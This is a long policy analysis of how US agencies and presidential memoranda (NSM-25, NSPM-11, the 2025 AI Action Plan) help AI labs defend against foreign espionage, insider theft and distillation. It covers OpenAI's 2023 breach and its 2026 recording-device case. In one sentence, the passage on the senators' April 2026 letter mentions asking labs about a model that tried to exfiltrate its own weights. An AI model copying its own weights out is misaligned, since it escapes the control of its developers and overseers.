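In April 2026, the FBI's counterintelligence chief called this technique "virtual recruitment". According to Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment'* (2026), an AI-generated summary of his remarks, foreign intelligence officers set up fake consultancies on job sites and social platforms. They pay a few hundred or a few thousand dollars for a harmless paper, then ask for trade secrets or classified information. AI makes the fake company look professional and can conduct the conversation in fluent English, so targets can no longer rely on bad grammar as a warning sign.

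The researcher tells the lab's security team, which calls the coordinator at the local field office. The team could also file a report at ic3.gov, the FBI's site for internet crime, and then call the field office with the complaint number, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises. The FBI warns on the site that the agency that receives a complaint decides whether to follow up. Labs have good reason to know the coordinator in advance, because a report filed only online may get no response.

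The coordinator passes the matter to counterintelligence agents, who interview the researcher and ask for the messages, the payment details and the client's profile. They compare these with the bureau's records. If the same consultancy has approached engineers at two other companies, the FBI may know, but the lab cannot find out by itself.

The agents' next step depends on what the researcher gave away and whether they can reach anyone involved. If the client is abroad and got nothing secret, the agents may only tell the lab what they can. The lab can then look for other employees the consultancy contacted and require approval for paid outside work. If the researcher sent something valuable, or the agents think they can identify the officer behind the offer, they may open a case. They might ask the researcher to keep replying and the lab to keep quiet, which would delay any warning to colleagues.

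The counterintelligence chief also said that anyone who contacts you to ask for a white paper or consulting is "usually a foreign intelligence officer or one of their agents". That is too sweeping for AI researchers, who regularly get genuine offers from investors and consultants. A lab that reported every offer would overwhelm the coordinator with false alarms. It makes more sense to report clients who can't show who they are, who pay well for very little work, or who start asking about unpublished research.

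A real case at OpenAI moved much faster. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the company found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from, traced it to an engineer and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

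Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. They have to prove what he did with the device, but they don't have to prove that he meant to benefit a foreign government, which an economic espionage charge would require. Ma reports that they do allege he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. It also helped that the San Francisco office could reach both the device and the suspect, which is rarely possible with a hacker.

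### What is on record

In July 2023 an FBI official said the bureau had a "productive and ongoing relationship" with AI companies. At about the same time, Anne Neuberger of the White House told CyberScoop that the government had given leading AI firms defensive cybersecurity briefings about their "data models". As reported, neither official named a company or described any change a company made as a result.

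A year later, on the Washington AI Network's podcast, Bryan Vorndran of the FBI's cyber division listed three priorities for the bureau's AI work. The first was defending against people who use AI to do harm, and the second was protecting American innovation, including AI developers' intellectual property. The bureau's own use of AI was "a distant third". Most of his examples that evening, though, were about fraud, fake sexual images and propaganda. Lenzner added that even with 38,000 employees, the FBI had limited resources for everything it had to cover.

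He also said that when the FBI prevented an attack or limited the damage, the company usually already had a relationship with the bureau. Even if that is true, the relationship may not explain the outcome, because a company that gets to know its field office before an attack probably also has a better security team.

The companies mostly mention the FBI when there is an arrest. Google said in March 2024 that it had investigated the engineer accused of stealing its AI secrets and quickly referred the case to law enforcement; a jury convicted him in 2026. OpenAI thanked the agents and prosecutors who handled the recording device. In October 2024, it had disclosed that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI staff. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said its filters had kept the messages out of employees' corporate inboxes.

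The labs have also been hiring people who know how the bureau works. OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security in August 2025, and Vorndran left for Microsoft, according to ExecutiveGov. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, according to workforce data that Ma cites. These employees will know whom to call in the government, and they also let a lab do some of the work it might otherwise ask the government to do.

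The government has not published how many briefings it gave AI labs, which labs received them, what officials said or what the labs did afterwards. Some of that secrecy is necessary, since a foreign service could learn from a list of briefings which of its operations the FBI had noticed. But a yearly total would reveal little, and without even that, outsiders can't judge how large the program is or whether it works. The complaints RAND heard in 2025 about unusable information suggest the program may not work well.

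### Whether to call: OpenAI in 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's messaging system and took details of the company's designs from an employee forum, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Executives had told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. OpenAI later told Business Insider that it had "identified and fixed" the underlying flaw.

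According to the Times's sources, the executives kept the breach from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't consider it a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no ties to a foreign government.

OpenAI may have been right that the hacker was a private individual, and nothing public suggests otherwise. But a private individual can work for a state. In 2017 the Justice Department charged two Russian intelligence officers with using criminal hackers to break into Yahoo. A freelancer can also steal first and look for a buyer later. The FBI and NSA have intelligence on foreign hackers that no company has, so they were better placed to judge whether this one had ties to a foreign government, but OpenAI made that judgment on its own. The absence of customer data would have mattered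 little to a foreign intelligence service, which would have wanted the design details.

Reporting the hack might also have let agents recognize the hacker's methods and warn other labs. Agents can get court orders for records held by internet companies, which a victim can't do alone. Prosecution was less likely if the hacker was overseas, and it becomes even less likely once old logs have been deleted.

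OpenAI also had reasons to keep the break-in quiet. ChatGPT was a few months old, and the news would have embarrassed the company in front of potential business customers. The FBI doesn't normally announce who has called it, but an indictment or a leak can make the matter public. A company that calls the FBI also loses some control, because it can't close a case once agents have opened one, and the agents may want to watch an intruder the company would rather shut out at once.

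An FBI investigation could also damage an AI lab by frightening its foreign researchers, even if it found the hacker. Labs employ many such researchers, and some might take an FBI visit as a sign that they were under suspicion. Under federal and California law, OpenAI can't refuse to employ people because of their nationality, and its head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" despite the risks.

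Keeping quiet about the breach made some employees trust OpenAI less. They worried that China could steal the company's technology and wondered how seriously it took security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep out foreign spies. OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the breach before he joined. It later fired him, but said this was not because of the concerns he had raised.

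On balance, OpenAI should have called the FBI. It could have done so without a public announcement, and since it had already told its whole staff, telling the FBI would hardly have made the secret harder to keep. A company that is still nervous can sometimes share anonymized information, which Barnes & Thornburg notes FBI cyber officials have offered to accept from some victims. That gives the bureau indicators to share, although agents can do much less for a victim they can't identify.

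Some listed companies also fear that calling the FBI about a cyber incident will start the deadline for disclosing it. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives them four business days to disclose an incident once they decide that it is material to investors. An FBI official tried to dispel that fear at a compliance conference in 2025, Corporate Compliance Insights reported. The deadline depends on the company's own judgment of materiality, and the attorney general can delay disclosure for national security reasons. The rule did not affect OpenAI in 2023, when it was privately held, but Anthropic went public in November 2026.

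OpenAI's quick referral of the recording device suggests that it has become more willing to report incidents. But this decision was much easier because the company had a physical device and a named suspect. An intrusion by someone who might work for a government would be a better test of that willingness.

### Congress asks the labs what they would report

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. They mainly discussed what their new models' hacking abilities meant for critical infrastructure, but also discussed the White House memorandum on Chinese distillation, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had briefed several other congressional committees and the White House that week.

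On 29 April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They asked whether each company could protect its weights from Chinese spies, how many people had privileged access to them and how it vetted and monitored those people. They also addressed the problem of 2023 by asking what policy each company had on notifying the government if it suspected that a foreign actor had copied its weights or other sensitive information. Any company without a policy was asked to explain why. The senators asked the same about a model that tried to exfiltrate its own weights. Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) lists all the questions.

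The senators also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and which jobs were closed to them. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* describes insider access as the focus of the letters. But a count of Chinese nationals is a poor measure of insider risk because it leaves out everyone else a foreign government might recruit, and the engineer arrested at OpenAI that October was a Saudi citizen. The questions about access and monitoring are more useful because they apply to anyone who can reach the weights.

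The letter was not a subpoena, so the companies could decline to answer. Two weeks later Senator Jim Banks (2026) asked which incidents AI companies should be "expected or mandated" to report as soon as they discover them, and gave the theft of model weights by China as an example. That summer, according to Fox, he promoted a provision in the annual defense bill that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats. As Fox described it, the provision would not have covered OpenAI's decision in 2023, because the hacker came from outside the company.

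## Setting intelligence priorities: the October 2024 national security memorandum

President Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election that Donald Trump won. In section 3.2, he ordered a review of US intelligence priorities with AI companies in mind. Intelligence agencies can't watch everyone, so they work from a list of priorities. When a lab calls the FBI about a suspicious investor, the bureau can add much more if those agencies have already been watching the people behind the money. The section is about a page long and also covers the AI supply chain and foreign investment.

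The memorandum includes a finding that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" the results of American AI research. US intelligence analysts use "almost certainly" when they consider something at least 95% likely. The finding is about what foreign states want, and the White House named no country and described no theft from a lab. It listed spying techniques that competitors had used against American science in general.

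Outside experts were more specific. In *Noteworthy* (2024), a copy of the memorandum annotated by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Bill Drexel named China and pointed out that a frontier model takes huge amounts of time and money to build but is easy to store, move and steal. Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote that technology companies know a great deal about AI, but the government could contribute its greater knowledge of foreign threats. She concluded that the government now saw AI companies as a strategic asset.

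President Biden's October 2024 memorandum made it US policy to protect AI research in companies, universities and civil society, and to provide "appropriate" help "as necessary". That wording let agencies decide how much help to give.

In the preceding section, Biden had also declared that bringing skilled foreigners into the American AI industry was a national security priority, subject to "all appropriate vetting". Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS asked whether officials would look at people's ties to particular countries and whether the same checks would apply to workers in private companies. A lab with many foreign researchers would need to know, but Biden left the details to the agencies.

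### What a change in intelligence priorities does

Biden gave the National Security Council staff and ODNI 90 days to review the President's Intelligence Priorities, which set out what the president most wants to know, and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which turns those priorities into more detailed guidance for the agencies. The reviewers had to recommend changes that would help the agencies identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI and closely related industries such as chipmaking.

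The framework is classified, but Der Spiegel described a leaked 2013 summary that rated topics country by country, from 1 for the highest interest to 5 for the lowest. Agencies use the ratings to decide where to assign their limited number of collectors and analysts.

Suppose a foreign security service starts compiling a list of engineers at American AI labs. The NSA may already be intercepting that service's messages, but it collects far more than its linguists can read. If threats to AI labs have a low priority rating, the linguists will read messages about missiles first, and the list may sit unread for months. A higher rating makes it more likely that someone will read the list. It might also lead the CIA to ask an existing source what the service wants from the engineers, and it would give an analyst a reason to write up the answer. The rating also has legal weight, because Biden's 2022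 order on electronic surveillance allowed agencies to intercept communications only in support of an approved intelligence priority.

A higher rating doesn't give agencies more linguists, though, so other work has to wait. It also doesn't guarantee that the engineers' employer will hear about the list. The framework guides what agencies collect and analyze, but giving a company a classified report in a form its staff may read requires a separate decision.

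Including chipmaking was sensible. Sam Howell of CNAS reported a marked rise in lawsuits by American companies accusing Chinese entities of stealing intellectual property since the United States tightened its chip export controls. Several large chip companies had also reported unprecedented attempts at theft. Howell argued that most of this spying used to be commercially motivated, but that China's goal of making its own advanced chips was now probably the larger motive. The lawsuits cover only thefts that companies noticed and chose to take to court. If Howell is right about the motive, intelligence collectors should pay as much attention to government planners as to rival companies.

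### What the fact sheet promised

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), published the same day as the memorandum, announced that gathering intelligence on competitors' operations against the American AI sector was now "a top-tier intelligence priority". This went further than the memorandum's public text, in which Biden had only asked for recommendations.

The fact sheet also promised that agencies would give AI developers the "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" they needed to protect their inventions. The memorandum's public text contains no such order. The closest provisions are the general promise of appropriate help and an instruction to the Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the NSA to publish unclassified guidance on AI security threats where appropriate, but neither amounts to a warning for a particular lab.

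The missing orders may be in the memorandum's classified annex, which would be a natural place for instructions about what to collect. The White House said only that the annex dealt with other sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. Or the fact sheet may have exaggerated, as it did when it described the AI Safety Institute as industry's main contact in the government. In the memorandum, Biden gave the institute that role only for the voluntary testing of models.

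The memorandum's promise to warn labs was of little practical use to them because it named no agency to call and set no deadline. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios promised to alert companies to distillation, which suggests that such warnings had not become routine.

### From a critical node to a locked door

Second, Biden gave ODNI, working with the Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, 180 days to identify "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways that foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The agencies then had to keep reducing those risks, as far as the law allowed.

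The memorandum doesn't define a critical node, but the obvious candidates are suppliers that would be hard to replace, such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Michael Depp of CNAS thought that supply-chain security got too little attention, partly because so much of the chain runs through allied countries. He cited recent Israeli supply-chain attacks, presumably the exploding pagers in Lebanon a month earlier, and the fear that bad weather could stop production.

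ODNI would have good reason to list a company that operated the data center where a lab trained its largest models, because the lab couldn't move its training elsewhere quickly. Copies of the unfinished model would also be on the company's premises.

Analysts would next consider how a foreign service could get in. It might bribe a technician who replaces broken drives, hack the software a contractor uses to service the cooling system remotely, or buy a stake in the operator. To delay the lab rather than steal from it, the service could attack the power supply.

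Since Biden asked for the most plausible routes, the analysts would have to rank these. If they knew that a foreign service had already used the same cooling software to break into a hospital, they would put the contractor's remote access near the top of the list.

ODNI can't order the operator to act, so other agencies would take over. The FBI could brief the operator's managers, and Homeland Security could offer to test the operator's network. The Commerce Department could consider restricting the suspect software. The operator might then block remote access except during supervised repairs and keep the cooling controls on a separate network from the training servers. The lab could encrypt its stored weights, so that a stolen drive would be useless without the key.

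The lab may have more influence here than the government, because it can write these requirements into its contract with the operator. But the lab and the operator may both be unaware of the hospital. Janet Egan of CNAS doubted that data centers could fully keep out the most capable state hackers without more help from national security agencies. To give that help, ODNI would have to share part of a list of weak points that it would rather keep secret, since a saboteur could also use it.

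### Gray-zone methods and critical technical artifacts

The memorandum next addresses "gray-zone methods", such as technology transfer and data localization requirements. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024), a section-by-section guide for Lawfare, describes these as tactics that don't trigger a clear legal response.

Data localization rules can expose a model even though they are about data. If a country requires its banks to process customer records within its borders, an American lab that wants the banks' business may have to run its model from a local data center, with a copy of the weights stored there. Local staff maintain the machines, and the local police can enter the building. Because the lab has agreed to this arrangement, there is no theft to investigate unless someone copies the weights.

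The White House was most concerned about "critical technical artifacts," which it defined as information that would "substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using" a model's capabilities if someone other than the developer had it. Under current methods, a model's weights always qualify, and its training data and code sometimes do. The definition is sensible because it depends on how much the information would help a thief. A carefully checked set of training examples might save months of work, whereas a web page that anyone can download would save almost none.

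Under the definition, however, an artifact is usually specific to one model or a group of related models. Egan welcomed the term because she took it to cover algorithms as well as weights, but it is doubtful that it covers a training technique that would improve almost any model. In its instruction on foreign investment, the White House listed "algorithmic improvements" separately from critical technical artifacts, which suggests that its drafters considered them different. A security rule that protected only the artifacts could therefore miss the know-how that, according to RAND, is harder to guard than weights.

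Under that instruction, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States had to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to such secrets. For example, a foreign fund might buy a small share of a lab and ask for a board seat and regular technical briefings. The committee could let the fund invest on condition that it gave up the briefings, or ask the president to block the deal.

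NSM-25's instruction added no new power, although the R Street Institute, a think tank, described it as a way to ban harmful transactions. The president could already block a deal on national security grounds. Biden had also told the committee in 2022 to consider how deals affect American leadership in AI, and NSM-25 made that advice more specific.

It was also poorly suited to countering gray-zone methods, because the committee generally has no authority over a lab's decision to place its weights in a foreign data center to win customers there. Export controls would suit that problem better, but section 3.2 doesn't mention them.

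### Two deadlines and a new president

The review of intelligence priorities was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office, and the list of critical nodes was due on 22 April. When the memorandum came out, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS noted that any deadline after the inauguration would depend on the next administration.

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on AI. That order had called for the memorandum, which also relied on its definitions. The memorandum was a separate directive and remained in force, but the policy it was part of had ended. Trump also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. Three days later, he issued another order directing advisers to identify actions taken under the revoked AI order that conflicted with his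 own policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them.

Officials working on the critical-nodes list that February therefore had valid instructions that might not stay in force until the deadline. The review of intelligence priorities was more likely to be finished, because almost all of its 90 days fell before the inauguration, but its recommendations would still have needed the support of Trump's team.

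It is not publicly known whether officials delivered either product. Biden didn't require them to publish the results, and there were good reasons to keep both secret. ODNI also had to send the president a detailed account of its work on the memorandum, including the annex, by 21 July 2025. That report was also for the president, so the lack of a public document is little evidence of whether the agencies did the work.

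The memorandum, NSM-25, remained in force for more than 16 months under Trump. He gave agencies some new protection work in his AI Action Plan of July 2025 but did not rescind the memorandum until 5 June 2026, when he signed NSPM-11.

### What NSPM-11 changed

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and accused Biden of burdening the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates" and making the military dependent on single vendors. Neither complaint was about counterintelligence, and Trump kept the aim of protecting American AI from foreign threats but pursued it differently.

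| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | Review priorities to improve warning of foreign intelligence threats to US AI | Prioritize foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the US |
| Supply chain | Identify critical nodes and reduce the risks to them | No equivalent task; partnerships may cover data-center security |
| Foreign investment | Consider whether a deal exposes AI secrets | No instruction |
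| Help for companies | "Appropriate" assistance "as necessary" | Voluntary partnerships within 120 days |
| Distillation | Not mentioned in section 3.2 | Named as a threat |
| Classified annex | Issued with the memorandum | Due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026 |

The biggest addition is in section 4(c). Trump gave the Secretary of War (his administration's title for the defense secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint exercises in which a team attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses, help vetting staff, joint security research and better protection for data centers. Companies could also get technical support like that given to defense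 contractors.

A lab that accepts that last offer could join an existing service instead of waiting for the NSA to create one. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government jobs, says the AI Security Center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already helps defense contractors keep out foreign hackers.

Help with vetting could be even more valuable. A lab can call an applicant's former boss, but it cannot tell whether that boss works for a foreign intelligence service. The government might know, though an applicant rejected on classified grounds could not dispute them.

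All of this is optional for the companies. Officials had to develop partnerships but could choose what to include in them, so a single agreement to exchange threat reports might have met the deadline.

The FBI has no named role in these partnerships, although it would be an obvious choice to help with vetting. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that NSPM-11 calls on agencies like the FBI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. But that phrase comes from a passage about getting new models to government users quickly, which doesn't name the bureau. The FBI director appears only in the memorandum's list of addressees. Biden's memorandum hadn't given the bureau much more. Section 3.2 named the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, and elsewhere the memorandum told the FBI to help publish guidance.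 NSPM-11 doesn't bar the FBI from joining in, but it doesn't tell labs that the bureau is the place to report a suspected spy.

The Commerce Department isn't mentioned at all, as Horizon notes, even though it controls technology exports and houses CAISI.

The change in intelligence collection may matter more. Biden wanted to know which foreign services were spying on American labs and how. Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize foreign AI, such as the models, chips and policies of rival countries. These overlap, because an agency that finds out how a Chinese company trained its model may also find that the company copied an American one. But an analyst studying Chinese models has little reason to look for a foreign service recruiting engineers in San Francisco. The agencies may still be looking for such recruitment under their normal counterintelligence priorities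 or under the new annex.

Losing the instruction on foreign investment probably made little difference. The investment committee kept its legal powers, and in February 2025 Trump had ordered tighter limits on Chinese-linked investment in sensitive technology. The critical-nodes task is the greater loss, because Biden had asked officials to examine the whole supply chain and find weaknesses that no single company could see. Help with data-center security covers only one part of that chain, and only for companies that want it.

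### How analysts judged the two memoranda

Much of the reaction to both documents concerned how the government itself would use AI. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union complained that national security agencies were being "left to police themselves", as Parrish and colleagues report, while ITI, a technology trade association, praised the larger role for the AI Safety Institute. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described NSPM-11 as a decisive shift from careful governance to fast adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the memorandum in Rocco's statement *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

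*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains essays by two former officials at the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, who had worked on the Pentagon's AI policy, saw "more continuity than change" for national security agencies. He was less sure that people would trust this White House to carry out the parts about accountability. His point about continuity is fair for the military's use of AI, but it fits lab protection less well because Trump replaced most of Biden's specific tasks in that area.

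Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, saw the partnerships as part of a bargain. The government can't build frontier models itself, so it offers the labs contracts, threat intelligence and help against distillation. In return it wants them to accept its terms, and it can end the contracts of labs that refuse.

The bargain is awkward for Anthropic. According to Nguyen, the company had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Yet Anthropic is also one of the main targets of Chinese distillation, and the NSA, which runs the partnerships, is part of the Pentagon. Under NSPM-11, when an agency must end a company's contracts, its head can grant an exception for up to a year for reasons that include threat intelligence sharing. The exception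 is wise because a foreign service that steals from a lab benefits just as much if the lab is on bad terms with the Pentagon.

### What the agencies delivered by December 2026

The NSA was working with AI companies before either president told it to. The Washington Times (2024) reported in September that the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center had signed up more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies in about four years and was forming a smaller number of partnerships with important AI companies. Some of the partnerships Trump ordered may therefore have already existed, which makes it hard to tell what NSPM-11 added.

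In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The deputy director was discussing the government's voluntary program for testing models and did not say which companies had joined. Testing models is different from protecting labs, and it might even add to the risk, because an unreleased model becomes harder to guard when more people have access to it.

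On 8 September, 95 days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the NSA published its advisory on Chinese distillation with CISA and the FBI. Sharing threat intelligence was one of the activities on Trump's list, and distillation was the threat he had named. But the advisory was public, so it isn't evidence of a partnership with a particular lab. CISA and the FBI were also outside the group that Trump had put in charge of the partnerships.

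The clearest public sign of delivery came on 8 December, about two months after the deadline, when the NSA told Axios it was working with AI labs to defend against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). This was a stronger warning than Biden's in 2024 because it described what foreign services were doing, not just what they wanted. But the agency did not name its partners, describe the help it was giving or mention NSPM-11.

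The NSA was also responding that day to a Reuters report that it was considering strict limits on the use of AI in cryptography research, and that labs had paused their work in the field under pressure from the agency. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the possible rules included requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive work and giving the NSA the first look at any important code-breaking discovery. The agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports".

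Both accounts could be true, since the NSA both breaks codes and protects secrets. But its two roles could make the partnerships harder to sustain. To get useful help, a lab would have to show the NSA where its defenses are weak, which researchers have access to its best work and perhaps what those researchers are working on. The lab may be less willing to share this information if it thinks the NSA could use it to restrict the lab's research.

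## Assigning protection work to agencies: the July 2025 AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, while NSM-25 was still in force, President Trump's advisers set out their own approach to AI in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*. Most of the plan is about cutting regulation, building data centers and selling American AI abroad. One short item, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", deals with theft from AI companies.

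The item contains a single recommendation. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CAISI and "other appropriate members" of the intelligence community should work with leading American developers so that the companies can protect their innovations from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". The item's introduction adds that the government must address risks to the companies' talent, intellectual property and systems.

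The White House was right to include insider threats. But the recommendation has no deadline or budget, and with three lead agencies and an open-ended group of others, a lab still wouldn't know whom to call. The recommendation doesn't name the FBI, though the bureau could take part as a member of the intelligence community. "Collaborate" could mean anything from a phone call every few months to sending NSA specialists to work inside a lab.

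### Protecting labs and protecting users

Elsewhere in the plan, "security" mostly means protecting people who use AI. A hospital that uses a model to read scans, for example, worries that someone will corrupt the training data or alter an image so that the model misses a tumor. Guidance on spotting altered images would help the hospital, but it wouldn't protect the lab that built the model from theft, such as a bribed engineer copying the weights.

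| Recommendation | Lead agencies | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Help developers guard against hackers and insiders | Defense, DHS, CAISI, intelligence agencies | AI developers |
| Set up the AI-ISAC | DHS, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Critical infrastructure that uses AI |
| Issue guidance on AI vulnerabilities and threats | DHS | Companies that use AI |
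| Write standards for high-security data centers | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | Military and intelligence users |
| Keep foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure | None named | Data centers, including those that labs use |
| Test American models for national security risks | CAISI | The public |
| Test rival countries' models for hidden flaws | CAISI | People who use those models |
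| Protect technology in research and universities, with allies | Commerce, State | Universities and research institutes |

CAISI tests American models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The results can also help labs with security. If a lab learns that its new model is unusually good at hacking, it knows that a theft would be unusually dangerous and can limit access before release.

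The White House also recommended collecting intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which Trump later ordered in NSPM-11. It encouraged companies to publish open models, whose weights anyone can download, so its concern about theft applies only to what developers choose to keep secret.

The plan's strictest security language covers data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House wanted these to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", because agencies will use AI on some of their most sensitive data. It recommended that the agencies write new technical standards with industry, but it set no deadline and didn't ask for the standards to be published.

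The plan's biggest gap is that private labs got no equivalent. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to run models from eight leading AI companies on its classified networks, according to the White House. The same model could therefore sit in a government data center built to resist foreign spies and in a commercial one with whatever protection the lab had chosen, and a thief would go after the commercial copy. The lab's systems also hold material that the Pentagon may never receive, such as unfinished models and research code.

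Applying the government's standards to the labs unchanged would be a mistake. A finished model can run on an isolated network with a small staff, all with security clearances. But researchers building the next model run experiments all day, move data between clusters of chips and bring in outside software, and many of them couldn't get a clearance. A lab could adopt some of the requirements, such as hardware that keeps a model's weights encrypted while it runs, and leave out those that would stop the research.

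### Recommendations without legal force

Every item in the plan is a "recommended policy action". Three of Trump's advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the introduction. They wrote that the plan's objective is to "articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver", according to a copy on Chiang's personal website. A summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, calls the plan's goals "nonbinding".

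Agencies can carry out some of the recommendations with the powers and staff they already have. DHS can invite the labs to a meeting without a new law, for example, but it needs money to run a threat-sharing center around the clock. A general duty on labs to report thefts would need a statute. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed three executive orders, one each on data center permits, exports of American AI and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. None covered the security of AI labs.

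In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) said that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what the agencies did. Bullock was still "particularly excited" about several parts of it, including the emphasis on physical and digital security at frontier labs. Bullock welcomed that emphasis because labs were not equipped to protect their weights and algorithmic secrets from China or other rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired, had made the same argument in his essay *Situational Awareness*.

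Bullock's diagnosis fits what happened at OpenAI in 2023, but the praise is generous. The recommendation about developers doesn't mention physical security or specify what kind of help it offers the labs.

A year later, a report urged the government to put AI on its list of critical infrastructure and make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centers (described in Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services. It would also settle which agency a lab should call, which the plan had left unclear.

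### How a threat report would pass between labs

The plan's most concrete proposal is the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. ISACs are hubs through which companies in an industry such as finance, water or health care warn each other about threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology rather than an industry. The White House wanted it to serve critical infrastructure, so it might focus mostly on attacks on banks and hospitals that use AI, but labs could also use it to warn each other about spies.

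Suppose someone posing as a recruiter sends a lab researcher a programming test that contains malware. The lab's security team takes the malware apart and records the file's digital fingerprint, the web address the malware contacts and the recruiter's email address. The team sends these to the center with a label showing how widely recipients may share them. The center's analysts remove the lab's name, compare the details with earlier reports and send an alert to the other members.

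A second lab searches its records and finds that two of its researchers received the same test a week earlier, and that one opened it on a work laptop. The security team disconnects the laptop and discovers that the malware also contacted another web address. It reports that address to the center, which passes it on to all members, including the first lab. If a government agency recognizes the address from a foreign spying operation, it can tell the members that they are probably dealing with a state, which the first lab couldn't have found out alone.

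Labs have reasons not to share reports of espionage with each other. A report may reveal a weakness or show which project the spies were after, and its readers work for the lab's closest competitors. The financial industry's ISAC has thousands of members, so removing a victim's name hides its identity fairly well. But there are only a few frontier labs, so the others could often guess which one was targeted.

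Sharing information about insiders is even harder. A lab that fires an engineer it suspects of spying may want to warn the companies where that engineer is likely to apply next, but a mistaken warning could ruin the engineer's career and expose the lab to a lawsuit. A shared list of suspected researchers could also revive the ethnic suspicion that the China Initiative caused.

Competitors also worry about antitrust law, especially if they act together on what they learn, such as by all refusing the same customer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection when they exchange technical details of cyber threats. The malware report would fit that law well. Distillation is less clear because the law excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service, and lawyers could dispute whether thousands of fake accounts amount to more than that. The law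 was also close to expiring in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

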